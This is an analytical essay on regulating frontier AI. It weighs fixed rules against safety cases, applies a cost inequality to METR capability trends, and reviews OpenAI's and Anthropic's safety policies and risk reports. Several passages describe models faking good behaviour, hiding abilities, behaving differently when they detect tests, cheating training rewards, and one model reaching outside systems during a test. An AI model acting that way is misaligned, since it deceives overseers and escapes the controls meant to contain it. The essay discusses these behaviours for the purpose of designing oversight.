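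Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires than to follow a duty that a court will define later. This matters less for safety cases in one respect, because the regulator decides before the system runs. But the developer has often made its most expensive design choices by then, as at Hartlepool, where inspectors objected to the boilers during construction.

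Some of the harm that people blame on rules comes from simplicity, and drafters can reduce it by putting more work into the drafting. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats how detailed a law is and when officials supply the detail as separate questions. Opponents of rules often compare a crude rule with a careful individual judgement, but a rule set in advance can also be detailed. The tenfold margin for lift ropes was set in advance and was crude. California's formula is also set in advance, but it adjusts for the speed of the rope.

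### The choice as an inequality

The inequality below extends Kaplow's reasoning to rules that fit some cases badly and eventually go out of date. It does not come from Kaplow's work. A rule is worth writing when

n × L × (s − r − m) > F

where

- n is the number of similar cases a year;
- L is the number of years for which the rule stays valid;
- s is the cost of reviewing one case by individual judgement;
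- r is the cost of reviewing one case under the rule;
- m is the added harm per case because the rule fits less well than a judgement would;
- F is the cost of drafting the rule.

The costs here include both the developer's and the regulator's. Suppose that drafting a rule costs $20 million, an individual review costs $5 million, a review under the rule costs $1 million, and the rule's poor fit to individual cases does $1 million of harm per case. The rule then saves 5 − 1 − 1 = $3 million per case. With ten cases a year, it saves $30 million a year and recovers its drafting cost after eight months. If it becomes obsolete after six months, it has saved $15 million, which is $5 million less than it cost to draft. If poor fit does more than $4 million of harm per case, the rule never recovers its drafting cost, however many cases there are.

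This rule is therefore better than judging each case only if it settles at least seven cases before it goes out of date. A regulator that sees one case a year would need the rule to last almost seven years.

Judging cases individually also tends to get cheaper with practice, because reviewers reuse their earlier answers. If the cost of a review fell from $5 million to $3 million, the rule would save only $1 million per case and take two years to break even. The FAA's special conditions on cybersecurity, for example, cost the agency about $92,000 a year. A general rule that eliminated this cost for 20 years would save the agency only $1.8 million. That saving is a weak reason to spend more than a decade working on the rule, so the main justification has to be saving applicants money or making requirements more consistent.

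The harm term, m, can also be negative, since reviewers make mistakes too. For a well-understood hazard, such as the one the Nimrod's safety case missed, a rule may be cheaper and safer than judging each case.

In practice a rule usually fits less well gradually, as the technology changes, rather than staying fully valid and then suddenly expiring. Suppose that m is $1 million in the first year and grows by $1 million each year. With the other numbers unchanged, the rule saves $30 million, $20 million and $10 million in its first three years and nothing in the fourth. By then the regulator is $40 million ahead after paying for the drafting, and it should withdraw the rule. If it keeps the rule for three more years, the losses cancel all the savings, and the regulator has lost the $20 million it spent on drafting.

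### What the inequality leaves out

Developers who know the test in advance can design for it. Kaplow's point about behaviour assumes that following the rule is the regulator's actual goal. This is roughly true of a speed limit, but less so of a measure that stands in for safety. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) revisited the choice without assuming that people always respond to laws as rational choice theory predicts. The password users who met the requirement for symbols by adding an exclamation mark show why that matters. A rule can itself increase the harm from poor fit, and drafters who estimate that harm from past cases will miss the increase.

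Developers can game case-by-case judgement too, because they know their own costs better than the regulator does. Under a regime like the British offshore one, an operator can reject a measure whose cost is out of proportion to the risk, so it has a reason to exaggerate the cost. A fixed rule leaves less room to argue that a measure costs too much.

The inequality also omits the option of waiting, because it only compares writing a rule now with never writing one. Suppose the regulator in the example thinks m is equally likely to be $1 million or $6 million, and expects any rule to be obsolete in five years. If it writes the rule today, it gains $130 million in the good case and loses $120 million in the bad case, for an average gain of $5 million. If it instead judges cases individually for a year and learns the value of m, it can write the rule only in the good case. It then gains $100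 million in the good case and nothing in the bad case, for an average gain of $50 million.

Much of the benefit of waiting disappears if the regulator can easily cancel a bad rule. Cancelling after one year would limit the loss in the bad case to $40 million and raise the average gain from acting today to $45 million. Interim rules and expiry dates are therefore valuable when regulators really use them. A regulator also learns little by waiting if its reviewers don't record their reasons, and the AEC's reviewers often didn't.

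David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the opposite danger in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is usually called the Collingridge dilemma, and steam boilers are a good example. France could regulate them early but had little experience of how they failed. By the time Parliament considered a rule, Britain already had too many engines to change easily.

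Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct later. This preference applies to rules too, because they become entrenched, as the NRC's cooling method did.

An average cost per case is a poor measure of irreversible harm. Suppose a small gap in a rule adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per case of an accident that costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 million per case, enough to make the rule in the example a mistake. Yet the regulator could apply it to 30 systems and have only about a 0.3 percent chance of seeing the accident. Experience would seem to support the rule until the accident happened, and by then it might be too late to correct the mistake. Separate reviewers can miss a rare danger too, but a gap in a rule affects every system at once.

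Waiting to write a rule is not always better, because the argument for waiting assumes that somebody competent will judge each case in the meantime. For most British and American factory boilers in the nineteenth century, the alternative to a rule was no independent review, and even a crude rule can improve on that if it errs on the safe side.

### AI progress and the time a standard takes

For frontier AI, the most troublesome factor is how long a rule will last. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software tasks that models can complete, using the 50 percent time horizon introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the models on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019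 and 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

ISO gives its committees up to three years to produce a standard on the default track and two on an accelerated one. The clock starts only when members have approved the proposal, according to ISO's planning chart, so the time spent on winning that approval comes on top. These are maximum times and a committee can finish sooner, but if the committee took all of it and AI progress kept one of the two measured rates, the time horizon would grow as follows:

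| Time to write the standard | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3.4 doublings, about 11 times longer | 6.7 doublings, about 100 times longer |
| 36 months | 5.1 doublings, about 35 times longer | 10 doublings, about 1,000 times longer |

The last figure should not be read as a forecast. METR (2026) warned in January that its estimates are imprecise. For example, it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The horizon also measures how much human labour a model can replace at a 50 percent success rate, not how long it can work alone.

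The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A change of that size would still leave between nine and eleven doublings in 36 months. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

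Some doublings in task length are harder than others, though. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The next ten doublings could be harder or easier than the last ten.

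*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) objects more broadly that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work. At an 80 percent success rate, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than those in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This is a good reason to doubt that models are becoming dangerous as fast as the charts suggest. But it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to standardise a capability test, because such a test is itself a benchmark and will go out of date as quickly as other benchmarks.

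### Why a capability test ages faster than a reporting duty

When a model can do almost every task in a test, the test can no longer distinguish a somewhat better model from a far better one. METR's own tests are an example. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the organisation had to build new ones as models improved. In March 2026, a year after METR introduced its time-horizon measure, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, described the benchmark as nearly saturated. It reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

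A committee that had started standardising those tasks in March 2025 could still have been voting on drafts in 2027. A standard's contents start to age when the committee settles them, but the standard is useful only after publication. If a test stays informative for one year and the committee needs three, the test stops being informative before anyone can apply the rule, so L is zero. Raising the number of cases or cutting the drafting budget would not help.

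A duty to report serious incidents depends much less on how capable the models are than a numerical limit does. If a model causes harm or escapes its test environment, the regulator will want to know about it regardless of whether the model can do an hour's work or a year's. Similarly, the French formula for boiler thickness would have needed new numbers for the stronger steel that replaced wrought iron, while Britain's 1882 duty to report boiler explosions covered boilers of either metal.

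The other terms also favour a reporting duty. A rule that fits some cases poorly does little harm, because an unnecessary report only takes some staff time. The number of cases also probably grows as more people use AI. The definition of an incident can still go out of date. A list of harms that seemed complete for chatbots might leave out an agent that copies itself to another company's computers, so the drafters would do better to define incidents by their consequences.

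Reports also give regulators the experience they need to write more specific rules later, which makes waiting more useful. But a report comes after the event, so it cannot replace a test of dangerous abilities where the first serious incident might be irreversible. For those abilities, Kaplow's separation of detail from timing suggests a compromise in which a regulator can require testing now and specify the tests in a document that it can revise within weeks.

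## Which parts of a frontier AI safety case could become rules now?

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) advise regulators to publish flexible guidelines on how they will assess safety cases, and then to "concretize" these into hard standards, meaning clear-cut requirements. Their example from aviation is a requirement that a navigation system estimate the aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles, with a stated reliability. They think such requirements are more objective than guidelines and make developers more accountable.

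Their summary recommends hard standards "where appropriate", but their full recommendation is to write them "to the greatest extent possible". A regulator who followed the summary could leave most of a safety case to the developer's argument, while one who followed the full recommendation would keep looking for more parts of it to turn into standards.

### The weight-security example

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had adopted a rule requiring specific measures to secure the weights once a model could survive and copy itself on the internet. Clymer and colleagues support this rule with a short argument that a model is probably safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if the developer has secured its weights and monitors its actions on the company's servers well enough.

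The rule covers less than the argument does:

| Can the model replicate? | Are its weights secure? | Does anyone monitor its actions? | Does the developer comply? | Does the argument support safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Either | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Either | No | No |

In the third row, the company has secured the weights, but nobody monitors what the model does on the servers. The company complies with the rule, but the argument gives no reason to think the model is safe. Anthropic could cover monitoring elsewhere in its policy, but a regulator who copied only this rule would lose that protection. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to state how each hard standard connects to its argument, which would make such gaps easier to spot.

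The argument also mainly covers a model that acts on its own. A model that cannot replicate itself might still help somebody make a biological weapon, so a full safety case would need further arguments.

### The reply from York

Feakins and colleagues reject the proposal because hard standards are static and safety cases are supposed to change with the system.

This objection doesn't rule out all hard standards. Clymer and colleagues would keep the safety case, have auditors check continuously whether it still holds, and revoke the developer's certificate if it doesn't. Britain's offshore regime, a leading example of goal-setting, also kept some fixed requirements, such as emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. The two sides disagree more about how much to harden than about whether to harden anything. If regulators hardened everything they could, developers might start to assume that meeting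 the standards was all they had to do for safety, which is what the Kemeny commission thought had happened in American nuclear power.

The York group's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that AI developers present a model as safe because they could not find anything wrong with it at release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and firing birds at it is only one step in showing this. For AI, similar decisions might include changing training to limit what a model can do with biological weapons, or considering, before building a new type of model, whether its reasoning will be hidden. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment and say only that others could adapt their framework to decisions about training.

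### What there is to codify

Anyone drafting rules for frontier AI has to rely mainly on templates, research agendas and companies' own guidelines, whereas the AEC's staff could draw on years of approved reactor applications when they wrote their criteria.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an argument that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Its main claims run as follows:

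1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it.
2. This is true of both conventional attacks and new kinds of attack.
3. For conventional attacks, experts have identified the easiest ways in which the model could help an attacker. For example, it might enable someone without expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
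4. Certain exercises are good substitutes for these attacks. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.
5. The model does not enable a non-expert to match the apprentice in these exercises.

The template concentrates on the easiest attacks because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Each step also depends on an assumption that the developer must defend, such as that the experts' list is complete or that the exercises resemble real attacks. The developer cannot test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so for those it relies on monitoring after release and on plans to respond and revise the safety case.

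Goemans and colleagues state the acceptable risk in words because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical risk. They also warn that some of the template's claims could turn out to be false.

The first three claims could stay much the same across several model generations, while the exercises would need replacing regularly. But the argument works only while models are weak. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous abilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but poorly suited to much more capable models. They expect that any AI able to automate half of cognitive work in a large economy would have some of the dangerous abilities. Models may already be close to that point in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that an OpenAI model had neared the company's "critical"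 cyber threshold. The developer of such a model would need to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities.

*Safety cases: A scalable approach to frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists open problems, including "To what extent do current training pipelines incentivize deceptive behaviour?" (quoted by Feakins and colleagues). Until researchers know which training methods encourage deception, a standard cannot specify which ones developers should avoid. The paper also proposes separate arguments for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case". The York group fears that this would hide how the stages affect one another, and a rule about a single component has the same weakness.

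### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines come closest to addressing the York group's complaint about timing. The company wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It calls a full safety case an aspiration and expects the guidelines to change.

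*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 (Bu), describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. The team has to review its training data, fix exercises that let a model earn rewards by cheating, and check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. It also has to harden the sandbox, the closed computing environment where the model runs, and keep tamper-proof records of what AI agents do there. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

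Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, the company should immediately begin its procedure for pausing all affected runs.

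Much of this is already written as checkable rules. An auditor can find out whether an alert paused a run or whether a dissent report exists. But OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, so there was little experience to show whether they worked.

### Sorting the components

Buhl and colleagues list conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules, and think most of them probably hold for frontier AI. Experts don't know which precise actions would make models safe, developers know more than regulators, and only a few well-funded companies are involved. These are good reasons not to replace the whole safety case with rules, but they apply to some parts of it more than others. For example, experts can easily specify how long a company should keep its records, even if they cannot specify how to train an honest model.

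A part of a safety case is ready to become a rule if developers or reviewers have repeatedly dealt with it in much the same way, two competent inspectors would agree on whether a developer had complied, and the requirement would still make sense for the next few generations of models. The AEC used a similar test in 1971, when it left out requirements that its reviewers had not yet developed and applied uniformly. The ratings here are judgements based on the evidence below.

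| Component | Repetition | Agreement on measurement | Stability | What could be a rule now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and disclosure | High | High | High | Most of it |
| Incident investigation | Low | High for records and deadlines, low for causes | High | Duties to keep records, investigate and publish |
| Secure test environments | Moderate | High for basic controls | Moderate | Basic controls |
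| Weight security | Moderate | High for controls, low for capability triggers | Moderate | Basic controls, without a capability trigger |
| Capability tests | High for testing in general, low for any one test | Low | Low | A duty to test and report |
| Arguments that a model's aims are sound | Low | Very low | Low | Disclosure of evidence |

### Format and disclosure

Developers already produce similar documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what twelve companies' policies have in common. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out the company's practices in terms of Californian and European legal requirements, including those on reporting, security and incidents. It also draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

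A rule on format could require every safety case to state its scope, its claims, the argument and evidence for each claim, its known weaknesses, and the events that would invalidate it. It could also require an account of the main safety decisions made during training, without prescribing those decisions. That would address much of the York group's complaint about timing.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could at first collect safety cases without the power to block a release. They would gain experience before deciding whether they needed stronger powers, and could use what they learned to write rules for less advanced models.

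The danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a company fills in the sections without thinking. A regulator can require a dissent report, for example, but cannot easily make an employee write a candid one. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that their dismissal from OpenAI left former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The three have an obvious interest in the dispute, but if the dismissals did have that effect, a report by an outsider would be worth more than one by an employee.

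### Incident investigation

There are few precedents for investigating a serious frontier AI incident. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation of the breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was "without precedent" and that staff were developing internal policies in real time. Two of the coauthors worked on that investigation.

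Regulators don't need many precedents to require companies to preserve evidence, though. OpenAI's guidelines call for the company to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and to publish its findings and planned improvements once an investigation ends. An inspector can check whether the company took these steps, no matter how capable the model was. The law could add a deadline for publication, because a company that decides when its own investigation ends can delay it.

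The methods for finding a cause are much less settled. The guidelines suggest two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of the training and see whether the bad behaviour disappears. In resampling, they run the model again from the same point to see whether it makes the same choice. A negative result from either can mislead, for example if either of two parts of the training is enough to cause the behaviour. A rule could require companies to explain what they tried and how confident they are, and leave the choice of experiment to the investigators.

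### Secure test environments

A company can isolate a model without knowing exactly what the model can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes keeping models in sandboxes during research. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models in environments that are not connected to the internet, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. The report also states that, for research jobs, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

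An inspector could check all of this with network tests and a stopwatch. But a committee that copied the 35-second limit would need to know what could go wrong in that time. Suppose each agent takes one action a second. One agent could take 35 actions before it stopped, while 10,000 agents working together could take 350,000. The same limit would give much weaker protection for the larger system, just as the invented tenfold margin was much less safe for a fast lift than for a slow one.

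Isolation will probably remain useful for future models, but a sandbox that holds one model may not hold one that is better at hacking. A standard could therefore require isolation, automatic stops and repeated attempts by independent testers to break out of the sandbox. It should not name a particular software barrier as sufficient.

Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power it needs. A company that adds such monitoring when its competitors don't gives up some of its lead, so a careful developer might welcome a rule that binds them too.

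### Weight security

More than one company has adopted the kind of weight-security rule that Clymer and colleagues discuss. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 policy required security controls once a model reached "High" ability to improve AI. The policy defined "High" as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly productive mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what researchers had in 2024.

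Auditors already know how to check who can access a file, whether the company encrypts it, and whether anyone could copy it out of the building unnoticed. They would find it much harder to agree on whether a model is equivalent to a mid-career engineer. These security controls are therefore closer to being ready to become rules than the capability threshold that triggers them.

A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring basic weight security for all frontier models, whether or not they have shown a dangerous ability. This would waste some money on models that turn out to be harmless, but Buhl and colleagues expect the rule to affect only a few well-funded companies. The greater burden would fall on developers who publish their weights for anyone to use, since a strict rule would prohibit such releases. But Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively withdraw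 a published model, because other people can copy and redistribute it. Whether to allow such releases is a political as well as a technical choice, and lawmakers should make it openly rather than leave it to a security standard.

The monitoring half of Clymer and colleagues' argument is less ready to become rules. Developers often rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Korbak and colleagues say that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, and that nobody yet knows how to develop models safely without it. A regulator can require developers to respond to every alert within a set time, but this does not help if the monitor misses the dangerous behaviour. Testers can plant 100 known kinds of misbehaviour and count how many the monitor catches, but this does not show whether it would catch kinds they have not thought of.

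OpenAI has suggested making the ability to monitor a model the first shared safety check for AI companies. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal left open both the threshold for the check and how to pass it. OpenAI did suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common measure of progress. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Developers can calculate perplexity precisely if they agree on the text, but it measures general ability, not whether anyone can monitor the model.

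### Capability tests

Most leading developers test for dangerous abilities, but they have not settled on tests that will last. About a year after METR introduced its time-horizon measure, its software tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. The example tests that Clymer and colleagues gave in 2024 are probably outdated too. One of them was whether a model could use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. By early 2026, models could complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, so opening an account would be little evidence of how close a model was to surviving on its own.

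Saturation is inconvenient but may not be dangerous. If a rule requires safeguards for any model that passes a test, and every new model passes, then they all must have safeguards. The main drawback is that some developers pay for safeguards they don't need.

A test that underestimates a model is worse, because it lets a dangerous model go without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues note that better prompting can greatly improve a model's score and that advanced models might deliberately hide what they can do. They recommend training the model on human demonstrations of each task before concluding that it is incapable. Even this can fail, because there may be too few demonstrations or the model may be able to do the task in a way the demonstrators did not show. Clymer and colleagues say researchers do not yet understand well when the method works.

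A regulator could require developers to test at set points, report how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and let outsiders repeat the work. It could use frequently revised guidance to recommend demonstrations and particular exercises. A fixed list of exercises and pass marks would better suit models some way behind the frontier, because regulators would already have evidence of how similar models had behaved in use.

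### Arguments that a model's aims are sound

Once a model is capable of serious harm, its developer may have to argue that the model would not cause harm even if it had the chance. In Clymer and colleagues' framework, the developer has to show that its evaluations of the model's behaviour are reliable and cover many circumstances, and that the model will keep behaving the same way after release. The second claim can fail if users present the model with situations that the testers did not, or if a rare input causes a catastrophic mistake. The model might also be faking good behaviour until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling this out will probably require fundamental advances in research.

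Researchers have begun to sketch such arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for example, builds on a training method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. But a sketch is much further from a standard than the cyber template, because the template at least ends in exercises that developers know how to run.

The first claim is also in doubt, because recent models often suspect that they are being tested. For this reason, OpenAI tells its teams in its guidelines to check whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. If a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is much weaker evidence in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model may still behave just as well when it thinks nobody is testing it.

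Suppose testers run 1,000 independent scenarios and see no misbehaviour. If the tests are representative of ordinary use, they can be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such cases. Now suppose the model's written output mentions a possible test in 960 of the scenarios, and the testers trust only the other 40. The same calculation then rules out only rates above about 7 percent. Even that is optimistic, because the model may have detected some of those 40 tests without mentioning it.

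For this reason, a pass mark on an alignment test would be a poor hard standard at present. A regulator could still require developers to publish their results, along with how often the model suspected it was being tested. It should not set a limit on that rate, because a developer could meet the limit by training the model not to mention its suspicions instead of designing more realistic tests. That would make the test results even harder to interpret.

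## What happened when AI companies set fixed thresholds early?

Since 2023, AI companies have experimented with early codification by publishing their own safety policies. In these policies, they named abilities that would make a model dangerous and promised what they would do if a model acquired one. They made many of these promises before any model had come close to having the abilities. No regulator had to approve the policies, and a company could rewrite its own at any time, although laws in California and elsewhere now require large developers to publish one.

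Under the first policies, if a model reached a specified capability, the company would put specified safeguards in place or stop work until it could. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar policies.

### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. For example, a model that could seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon would need ASL-3 safeguards, stricter than those of ASL-2. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

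In its retrospective, Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank because it could not yet tell what models several generations away would need. The AEC also left immature requirements out of its reactor criteria in 1971, but its reviewers kept handling those questions plant by plant. Anthropic, by contrast, had in effect promised to stop if it could not meet requirements it had not yet written.

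The policy's detailed requirements caused trouble within a year. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) lists where it had fallen short by October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and had replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the policy with others it thought better. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the tests had not established the required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale, because nobody could predict capabilities that precisely. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It doubled the testing interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

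In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. In May the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection of model weights against sophisticated insiders, and put ASL-3 safeguards into force for the first time.

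The fixed requirement at this level led Anthropic to develop better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. When the company was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

### The revision of February 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

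The research thresholds had the same problem. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's own plans for safety work became public goals, on which it would grade its progress, rather than firm commitments.

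The recommendations also drop the safety levels. Instead, a developer would make a "strong argument" that, for example, its models will not make users significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had thus moved from prescriptive rules towards safety cases, as Britain did with oil platforms after Piper Alpha. Unlike the British operators, though, Anthropic does not have to convince a regulator or anyone else. The company acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong enough, and would prefer third parties to decide.

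Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. The test results were too ambiguous to support a strong case for action by other companies or governments, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Some safeguards that more capable models would need also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report had called its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic added that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

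Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet. The company says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. A promise that is openly abandoned is at least easier to criticise than one that stays in place but requires little.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now saw every AI company's safety promises as worthless. Anthropic told *Business Insider* that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. In June, after the company had given up its own commitment to slow or pause AI development, its research arm argued that the world should keep that option open, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself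 faster than expected*.

According to Mowshowitz, many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. Critics also asked why other companies should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. If they reason this way, the revision defeats one of the policy's original purposes, which was to encourage other companies to adopt similar safeguards.

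### Risk reports take over the argument

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, resembles the outline of a safety case. The section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, contains eight numbered claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has not noticed is very unlikely. Four narrower claims support it, covering experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and test results. Another section lists ways the argument could be wrong.

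Outsiders can check an argument laid out like this. When METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, it agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. These weaknesses would have stayed hidden if Anthropic had only announced that the model was below the threshold.

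The reviewers have limited power, though. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to approve reviewers. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share-offering documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

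The August report also revealed a failure under the old rules. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the required classifiers had not covered some contractors' traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. No inspector was checking this requirement, though it would have been easy to check. The gap is a reason to doubt how much even a clear threshold achieves when only the company monitors compliance.

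### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

In version 3.4, Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still faster progress.

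In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient at using it, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the total is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. Using that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2, and no current measurement could reliably detect that difference.

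METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought the public report understated the acceleration and found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

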